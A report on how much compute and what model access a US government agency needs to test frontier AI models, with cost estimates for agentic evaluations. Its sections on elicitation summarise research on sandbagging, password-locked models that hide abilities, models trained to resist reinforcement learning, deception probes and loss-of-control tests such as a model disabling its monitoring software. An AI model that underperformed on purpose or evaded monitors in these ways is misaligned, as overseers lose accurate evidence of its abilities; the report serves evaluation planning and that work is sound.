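# The compute a government agency needs to test frontier AI models independently

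## What testing a frontier model requires, and who tests for the US government

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Claude. Governments test these models to find out whether the models could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether they do things their developers did not intend. In the United States, this testing is done by the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026, the office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its nearest counterpart abroad is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

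Testing requires compute, or processing capacity, measured in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), arithmetic operations or dollars. Much of the world's supply belongs to companies whose models the agency is testing, so a government tester's compute plan has to cover whose chips to use as well as how many.

### What happens in a test

Researchers typically test an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what the system can do, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying.

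DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is among the simplest kinds of test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and Scale ran them on roughly 30 frontier models. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

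Every question in such a test goes through the same steps. Software splits the text into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. "Acid" is probably one token, while a long chemical name may take six or seven. The tokens go to specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model has so many weights that a server has to split them over several chips. The chips combine the weights with the tokens to produce one token of the answer, add it to the text and repeat the process until the answer is complete. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it happens every time a chatbot replies to someone. Finally, a program compares the answer with a stored one, or a human expert or a second model marks it. Marking by a second model uses more tokens.

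If a question and its answer total 2,000 tokens, one pass through 600 questions takes 1.2 million tokens. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a careful tester asks each question several times. Ten passes on each of 30 models would take 360 million tokens.

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show all it can do, for example by letting it try a synthesis problem twenty times and counting the best attempt. Testers can go further by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it more, perhaps on a few thousand worked answers to dangerous questions, until it stops refusing such questions. This changes the weights, so the tester needs either the weights or the developer's help.

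The main practical difference between models is who holds their weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of many of its models, and anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter these open-weight models. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model over a network, which makes Astra a closed model.

### The two sets of machines in an agentic test

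In an agentic test, the model uses tools over many steps. For example, a tester might tell it to break into a practice network and let it issue commands for several hours. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results to the model and keeps a record of the work so far.

The test uses one set of hardware to run the model and another for the test environment. The model runs on chips, and the environment is a practice network made up mostly of ordinary servers running simulated computers for the model to attack. The chips produce a command, the scaffold sends it to the environment, a machine there executes it, and the output goes back to the chips as new tokens. The two sets of hardware can be in different buildings and have different owners, so an agency can build the practice network on its own servers while the model runs on the developer's.

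Under that split, the agency keeps the design of the network and the marking scheme to itself, but everything the model reads or writes passes through the developer's machines. The developer could log it all and train on the secret questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests (they do well on the test without having the general ability), so governments need tests no model has seen.

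Agentic tests also take more work to score and more runs to measure precisely. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of November 2026 that when an agent books a flight, the final booking can look correct even though the agent made a huge mistake on the way, which a tester can find only by reading all its steps. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that each widening of an evaluation, from a model to a system to several agents, adds sources of variance. Halving the statistical error in an average score takes four times as many independent runs, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of runs. Even a precise score may not apply beyond the test, and extra compute does little to change that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in the same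 report that results are rarely informative outside the specific settings of the test.

### Four ways to supply the chips

The most direct way to test a model is on the developer's servers, where the weights stay in place. The tester either sends questions over a network or works on the company's systems on-site. In autumn 2026, OpenAI agreed to give on-site access to four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may see material including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

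An agency can also accept credits, which work like vouchers, or donated capacity. Some credits pay for tokens from a developer's own service, so the tester can still only send text in and get text out. Others pay for chips at a cloud company, where the tester can run any software. Donated credits and free use of a developer's servers are both borrowed compute, meaning capacity that the tester neither owns nor buys at the ordinary price.

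A government tester can also seek time on public supercomputers, either by applying to a national laboratory or through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, data and models.

Lastly, the agency can rent or buy chips out of its own budget. It would pay for rented chips by the hour, and the provider would take care of the building, electricity and repairs. If the agency bought chips, it would have to provide all of these itself and keep paying for them when no test was running.

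An agency with enough chips can run open-weight models freely, on a supercomputer or in its own server room. To run a closed model there, it also needs the developer to hand over a copy of the weights or install them under some kind of protection. The weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, so an agency that buys a large cluster may still have to test closed models on the developer's machines.

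### What independence means

People who want testing to be independent may have any of three things in mind, and the supply of compute affects each differently.

The first requirement is control over how the test runs. This includes deciding how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it can use, which safeguards are off and what the developer can watch. If the developer makes these decisions, the tester may never see the model's full capabilities.

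Financial independence from developers is a separate issue. NPR found that outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the government's evaluation standards, partly because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for funding. Google and Microsoft both rent out chips, but accepting cloud credits from either would complicate CAISI's financial independence because it tests models that they develop.

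A tester also needs assurance, beyond a developer's goodwill, that it will still have access the next year if it criticises the company. Leading developers have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but AP points out that the companies can also limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

An agency can have one of these without the others. If it pays full price for tokens from a developer's service, it owes the developer nothing but still has little control. A donated cluster can give it complete control, but only while the donation lasts.

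| Source of chips | Control over the test | Developer's money | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer sets the limits and can log the test | Developer bears the cost unless the agency pays | Lasts while the developer agrees |
| Credits or donated capacity | Wide on donated chips, narrow on credits for a developer's own service | Involved whenever the donor also builds models | Ends with the credits |
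| Public supercomputers | Wide, within the host's rules, if the agency has the weights | Usually none | Depends on allocations and queues |
| Rented or owned chips | Widest, if the agency has the weights | None, though a landlord may also be a developer | Lasts while the budget does |

### CAISSI at the end of 2026

CAISI, the US government's tester, works by voluntary agreement with five developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.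 Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which reduces the work of getting past refusals. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST did not state in the announcement whose chips run the models or who pays for them, the details that would be most useful for planning compute.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody is legally required to act on the centre's findings. Its budget is also small. AP puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Bills in Congress would increase CAISI's budget, but for now the current one has to cover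 any chips the centre rents or buys.

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre still publishes other work. On 24 November, NIST asked for public comment on a CAISSI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. But a draft on method is a poor substitute for test reports, which can show how many attempts and tokens a tester allowed. Without new reports, outsiders have less evidence for judging whether CAISSI has enough compute.

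The centre has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST is filling in. Two former officials, whom AP does not name, said that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Even an agency that owned all its chips would still face this question of independence from politicians.

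### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a second federal testing arrangement alongside CAISI's agreements. Its testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a determination the NSA's director makes after consulting other officials. The three departments must consult NIST's director, among others, but the order mentions neither CAISI nor computing capacity. It also rules out mandatory licensing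 of new models.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get a model early, chiefly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The period is counted back from that early release, which may come well before the public one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the provision the same way.

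A window this short increases the number of chips a tester needs at once. A set of tests that uses 60,000 chip-hours would keep about seven chips busy if spread over a year, but it needs about 83 chips to finish in 30 days, and 250 if the developer grants only ten. An agency that plans for its average use over the year will run out of capacity when a new model arrives. If it buys enough chips for its busiest month, it must find other work for them afterwards. Classified test questions further limit which machines the agency can use, since they can presumably go only on machines cleared to hold them, which would exclude a developer's ordinary servers.

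How the framework deals with any of this is not public. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. A coalition from left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read it and open-source developers mostly have not. CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Liu objects that the NSA director both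 sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

No published version had appeared by early December 2026, and the administration's public efforts had moved towards auditors hired by the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, all signatories of a voluntary White House accord, agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked in the AP report what role that leaves for government testing. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October to recommend how to oversee the technology, may give an official answer. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that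 the task force has 120 days, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

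## Which tests need which kind of access

A compute plan starts with a list of the questions the agency has to answer and the access each one requires. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent can type in the request like any customer. To find out whether the model can explain it correctly, the agency needs a version that does not refuse, and perhaps permission to train that version further. A model can run only where its weights are, so the access determines whose chips run the tests.

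*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three bands. Black-box access lets a tester see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or some ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives full use of the internals. Hardware planning needs five levels rather than three, because fine-tuning a model, reading its internals and holding its weights require different work on different machines.

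### Five levels of access

The public interface is the service that any customer can buy. The tester sends text, the developer's chips (or those of its cloud provider) run the model, and the agency pays by the token. This is the right access for testing the product as sold, with its refusals and filters working. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of audit, known as black-box, on the grounds that its results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice. But the public interface is poor for measuring ability, because if the model declines a question about pathogens, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast a customer can send requests may leave the tester with too few runs for a statistically significant result. Also, by the time a model is on sale, it is too late to advise the developer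 against releasing it.

A developer can also set up a private interface to a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. Some refusals are trained into the weights, so the developer has to supply a different version, usually known as a helpful-only model. Other safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, which the developer can switch off. Sometimes the tester also sees the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, which helps to distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a lack of ability.

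With this access, the agency can estimate what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. CAISI has often had such versions from developers. Better prompts, better scaffolds and more tokens can raise the scores further, but they take more work and compute. The tester sees only the abilities that these methods bring out, and learns nothing about how well the safeguards on the released product work. An agency that wants to test those safeguards as well needs the released version too. The model still runs on the developer's chips, and the developer has to keep a special copy running for one user.

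Fine-tuning through the developer's interface lets the agency change a model without holding its weights. The agency uploads training examples, the developer's chips adjust the weights and save an altered copy, and the agency sends its test questions to that copy. OpenAI already offered customers such a service for GPT-3.5 when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the options for auditors. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are worked answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute because the model must generate the attempts, and a simple upload service may not support it.

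Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show when prompted. If the developer sells fine-tuning to customers, it also shows what they could turn the model into. But the agency cannot tell from a higher score whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training. Fine-tuning also creates a security risk, because the agency would be uploading worked answers to questions about weapons, which may be its most sensitive material, to a company's servers.

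At the next level of access, testers can inspect the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical classifier, to recognise patterns in the activations, such as those that accompany a false statement. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If a classifier could not tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Probes also raise false alarms, so a positive result justifies further investigation but is not proof.

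Activations are computed on the chips that run the model, and for a closed model those are the developer's. If the developer exported the activations, the agency could train its probes on modest machines of its own, but it would need plenty of storage. If a model represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer, one layer's activations for 100 million tokens fill 2 terabytes.

Developers can give testers more limited access to a model's internals by showing the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which can save compute. Suppose a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only the answers needs 100 attempts to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while a tester who sees the probabilities can get the rate from one attempt. This works only when the model answers without a long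 chain of thought first.

Having the weights gives the agency all of this on chips it controls. It can fine-tune however it likes, keep its questions secret from the developer and repeat a test two years later on exactly the same model. It still would not learn how the developer's product behaves with its filters and tools attached, or what was in the training data. The agency also needs the skill to use the weights. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning depends on code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months getting right, so an agency that receives only the weights must do a lot of work before its first useful training run.

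### What the agency's own chips can do

An agency testing a closed model can use its own chips to run the test environment and the graders (the programs and separate models that mark the answers). It can run the tested model on those chips only if the developer hands over the weights.

In a hacking test, for example, the agency's GPUs might run an open-weight model that reads the transcripts and marks them. Doubling those GPUs would speed up the marking, but the test itself would take just as long, because the developer's GPUs produce every command.

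With an open-weight model, the agency can run every test itself. It also has more reason to fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. A request for a GPU cluster should therefore name the models the cluster will hold. If they are all closed models whose developers haven't agreed to share the weights, the agency would be buying a very expensive cluster that it could use only to grade the models' answers.

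The table lists the access and hardware that each main kind of test needs. The work in the fourth column runs on the developer's chips if the model is closed and on the agency's chips if it is open-weight.

| Test | Access to start with | What deeper access adds | Work for the chips that hold the weights | Work for the agency's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released product | Public interface | Switching off one filter at a time shows which one stopped a request | Answering prompts | Storing prompts, marking replies |
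| Cyber | Safeguards off, with tools | Fine-tuning shows whether training raises the ceiling | Long runs with many tokens, any training | Practice networks, scoring, review of commands |
| Biological | Safeguards off, with web search | Fine-tuning on expert answers can bring out more knowledge | Question sets, research tasks, any training | Marking by open-weight models and experts |
| Deception, including deliberate underperformance | Release version with chain of thought visible | Fine-tuning can recover hidden ability, and activations can carry signs that the text lacks | Test runs, training runs, recording activations | Training probes, reading transcripts |
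| Loss of control | Release version with tools and chain of thought visible, plus a version with safeguards off | Activations may help show whether the model treats the scene as a test | Long runs with many tokens | Simulated offices and servers, review of each step |

Loss-of-control tests check whether a model could act against its operators, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it, and whether it would. Testers can reasonably fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards to measure what it is able to do. But these changes alter its behaviour, so testers have to use the released model to find out what that model is inclined to do.

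An agency will need the deepest access only for some releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access when the decision to deploy depends on the results. An agency could use the table to choose its tests and this scale to decide how much access to use for each one.

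### Whether fine-tuning finds what prompting misses

Fine-tuning requires extra compute for training runs and more from the developer, so a planner needs to know whether it reveals capabilities that good prompting would miss. This is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows for certain which capabilities they have but don't show.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by creating the hidden ability themselves. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. The models had about 7 billion weights, which was small even then. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without using the password. Their main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering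 multiple-choice exam questions.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples, possibly because a single-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one branch of maths also recovered hidden performance in the others.

Training on worked answers failed when the answers came from a weaker model that often got them wrong. Performance stayed below the model's true ceiling however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs no worked answers, recovered most of the ability in code and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on maths, because the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution that the training had little to reward. The need for good examples matters in tests of very advanced abilities, because if a model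 is better at something than any human expert, the agency may have no one who can write them.

Greenblatt and colleagues also warned that a password is a simple kind of lock, and that real hidden abilities could be harder to unlock than those behind a password. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock.

Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI later set up a harder version, in which one team tried to fool another (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. The first team built five models. Two were versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, trained to imitate an 8-billion-weight Llama in some or all of the tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd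 habits, such as using many double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the models' text and activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three normal models was sandbagging, and the only model they would have cleared for deployment was one of the two that were sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two of the five correctly.

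Fine-tuning worked better than that score suggests. Training on one correct example from the test in question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The investigators ran out of time to train one of them on the hacking exercises where it was underperforming, but when the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. A model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a gain was not proof of sandbagging. An agency can still use the score after training to measure what a model can do, but it needs more evidence to tell whether the model was deceiving it.

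Training the models not to refuse brought out no hidden ability, so an agency with access to a version without safeguards could still miss sandbagging. Training on one kind of test also did not reliably expose a model that underperformed only on another. Because the training examples have to match the test, an agency with 12 tests should budget for at least 12 small training runs per model.

Access to activations was of limited help. Deception probes gave raised readings on one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also responded to double negatives from the model that was not sandbagging, and the investigators did not trust them enough to use them as evidence. All of these results come from two sandbagging models built from the same original, so the figures do not show how often a real test would succeed.

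More recent work suggests an agency should not depend on a single training method. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning could fail to recover a hidden ability in models trained to resist it, while supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered it quickly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explores intervening in the model's internal components instead of retraining it. This would require deep access but presumably less compute than a training run.

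In all these experiments, the researchers had created the hidden ability themselves. The best evidence on a model that nobody had locked comes from OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, mainly through reinforcement learning, to see what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

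In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, most of all on a set of long questions about biological threats. The release version scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so a tester with a safeguards-off version and a search tool could probably get much of the improvement without a large training run. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

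Hacking scores barely changed. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. No model in the comparison solved any of the more realistic practice networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to use tools. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

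According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets and better scaffolds might have produced higher scores. The hacking result in particular may not carry over to later models with different weaknesses.

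The study by Wallace and colleagues gives some idea of what a worst-case test costs, because it assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. It does not report the cost of its own runs, but even $1 million would be a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, as reported by AP, so the agency could not run such a test for every model in every field. It could sensibly start by testing models with safeguards off and good tools, then run small fine-tuning jobs matched to each test, and save large reinforcement-learning runs for models that come close to a threshold that matters.

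### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on queries alone. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding rare failures, such as bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. With queries alone, auditors also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. With access to the internals, they can search for failures more efficiently, look for their causes and fine-tune the model to expose dormant abilities.

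All of this shows that a tester needs more than queries, but not that it needs its own copy of the weights, and Casper and colleagues do not claim that it does. They propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. In their comparison of techniques, this allows everything else that full possession allows, including fine-tuning and studying activations.

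Developers can give auditors more access than customers get by providing a more flexible interface. The auditors might write their tests against a mock model, then submit the code to run on the real one. An agency could host the mock model on its own GPUs and catch mistakes before the real test begins. Developers can also bring the auditors to a secure room at their offices. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

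Neither is simple to arrange. A tester could use some of the information it might ask for to reconstruct part of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. The developer therefore needs a way to refuse certain requests, which gives it some control over the test. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate the disputes. They also said in 2024 that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface was still an open research problem.

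Secure enclaves might also eventually let an agency run a closed model on its own hardware without seeing the weights. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must probably become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. An agency planning now should not assume that enclaves will let it run closed models on its own cluster.

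Deep access is also of little use if it lasts only a few days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but probably not to build new ones or repeat a failed training run.

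Casper and colleagues seem right that, technically, a tester could do nearly all of the work in the table on the developer's machines, if the developer built the interface and allowed enough time. The tester would still have to trust that it was getting the right model, and its access could be withdrawn.

UK AISI lost that permission in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico's sources said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House had dropped the request by 12 October. UK AISI is far better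 funded than CAISI, but more chips would not have let it test those models before release.

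## Estimating the cost of running agentic tests

Agentic tests use far more tokens than question-and-answer tests. A single long hacking attempt can use as many as 50,000 exam questions at 2,000 tokens each. An agency can estimate the bill with one formula:

**Cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token × elicitation configurations + grading + test environment**

An elicitation configuration is the combination of model version, scaffold and prompts used to run the tests. The price per token is an average, because developers charge more for output than for input. The costs of grading and the test environment also rise with the number of attempts, so an agency should not treat them as fixed costs.

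### A worked case

For example, an agency might have 200 short tasks, such as breaking into a single machine, and allow 5 million tokens per attempt. It might also have 50 long tasks, such as taking over a practice corporate network, and allow 100 million tokens per attempt. If the model gets 10 attempts at every task, the short tasks take 10 billion tokens and the long tasks 50 billion, so one pass through all the tests takes 60 billion.

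Suppose 95% of the tokens are input and the model is Claude Opus 5.5, whose list prices are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose also that 90% of the input is cached, meaning the developer's servers have already processed it and can reuse the results. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
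| Uncached input | 5.7 billion | $4.00 | $22,800 |
| Cached input | 51.3 billion | $0.40 | $20,520 |
| Output | 3 billion | $20.00 | $60,000 |
| Total | 60 billion | $1.72 on average | $103,320 |

One pass costs about $103,000. An attempt costs about $9 on a short task and about $172 on a long one, so the 50 long tasks account for five-sixths of the total.

### Why most of the input is cached

The model keeps no memory between steps, so the scaffold sends it the whole record of its work at each step. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. By then it has processed about 5 million tokens in total, although the record is only 100,000 tokens long.

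The developer's servers can store the numbers they computed for the earlier part of the record and process only the new text. In this simple example, 98% of the input would be cached. The worked case assumes 90% because stored results expire, sometimes while a slow tool is still running, and because scaffolds occasionally shorten the record. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, used a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with a summary once the record passed 130,000 tokens. The summary is new text, so the servers have to process it.

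Without caching, the same pass would cost $288,000. The estimate is also sensitive to output, which makes up 5% of the tokens in the worked case but 58% of the cost. If output doubled to 10% of the tokens, the pass would cost about $161,000. If output fell to 2% and 95% of the input was cached, it would cost about $58,000. A developer may also charge extra for storing text in the cache, and a 25% surcharge on the uncached input would add $5,700.

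An agency can replace these guesses with measurements by running a few attempts from each tier and logging the three kinds of token separately. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of testing scientific agents this way, from the usage recorded for each run by Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

Published token counts can be too low for estimating cost, because some leave out the text a model rereads at each turn. In Goel, Chandak and colleagues' *FutureSim* (2026), models forecast three months of world events as the news came in, and one run of GPT-5.5 took 3,700 turns and 12.4 million tokens. That total appears to count each piece of text once. If the model reread an average of 50,000 tokens at every turn, the developer would have billed for about 185 million tokens.

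### From one pass to a year of testing

The $103,000 pays for testing one configuration of the model. A modest plan might include two configurations, such as a basic scaffold and a better one. A thorough plan might include three versions of the model (as released, with safeguards off, and fine-tuned) in five scaffolds each, for a total of 15 configurations. The table excludes the cost of fine-tuning.

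| Configurations | One model | 20 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $103,000 | $2.1 million |
| 2 | $207,000 | $4.1 million |
| 15 | $1.55 million | $31 million |

Testing would therefore cost between about $4 million and $31 million a year, depending on the configurations chosen. The higher figure is roughly three times CAISSI's reported annual budget, and it is uncertain whether the extra $27 million would buy better results. Goel and colleagues found that a scaffold with structured memory and forecasting guidelines substantially improved the accuracy of several open-weight models. But *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that in an earlier test on open mathematical conjectures, neither helper agents nor a library of papers raised accuracy above that of a basic agent.

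A sensible compromise is to try all 15 configurations on a tenth of the tasks, then run the best two on the full set. That comes to three and a half passes, or about $362,000 per model. The sample has to include long tasks, or the agency could discard a scaffold whose main benefit is keeping a model on track after several hours.

### Grading and the test environment

Hacking tests are cheap to score when success means retrieving a hidden string of text, because a short program can check it. Reading the transcripts costs more. In the worked case, the uncached input roughly equals the new text in all the transcripts, so having a second model read them once at the same price would add about $23,000.

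Some work also needs human graders. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked coding agents to convert data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format. Two people independently rated 1,236 decisions the agents made in 48 runs, or about 26 decisions per run. At that rate, the 2,500 attempts in the worked case would contain about 64,000 decisions. AI judges were unreliable at catching errors on their own but could grade the work when they had detailed reference solutions. An agency might therefore save money by having experts write those solutions once, though it would still need people to check a sample of the AI judges' grades.

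The cost of the test environment depends on how long it runs. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the 5 million output tokens in a long attempt take about 28 hours, not counting the time the tools need. If the practice network consists of 20 small virtual machines at 10 cents an hour each, the machines for the 500 long attempts would cost about $28,000, more than a quarter of the cost of the tokens for the whole pass.

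Test environments that do heavy computation need their own chips, separate from those that run the model. Zhang and Branson gave each run up to 24 hours, at least 320 gigabytes of RAM, and a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of its own memory. To do 50 such runs at once, an agency would need 50 GPUs and at least 16 terabytes of RAM, even if the model itself ran on the developer's servers.

### Why rate limits can bind before money does

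Developers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, so an agency with enough money can still fail to finish its tests in time. The table shows the average speed the worked case requires if the tests run continuously.

| Configurations | Tokens per second over 14 days | Tokens per second over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 99,000 | 46,000 |
| 15 | 744,000 | 347,000 |

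If the developer limits the agency to 2 million tokens a minute, one pass through the tests would take 21 days and two would take 42, which is longer than the 30 days the executive order allows. The second pass would cost only another $103,000, but the agency could not finish it in time.

Cached input may not count towards the limit, because the developer needs less compute to process it. If it doesn't count, the agency needs only about 7,200 tokens a second to finish one pass in 14 days. Before the test starts, the agency should find out whether cached input counts and ask for an account limit high enough for the busiest hour, not just the average.

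Long attempts also have to run in parallel. At 50 output tokens a second, one pass takes almost 17,000 hours to generate, so about 50 attempts have to run at once to finish in 14 days. Each needs its own copy of the practice network, because two attempts on the same network would interfere with each other. Tests that start late or crash increase the number of attempts and networks needed at once, so a plan that only just fits into 14 days probably won't work.

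### What agentic tests have cost in practice

In the worked case, a long attempt costs $172. Published costs range from under $1 to more than $1,000 per attempt, depending mostly on the task and the limit.

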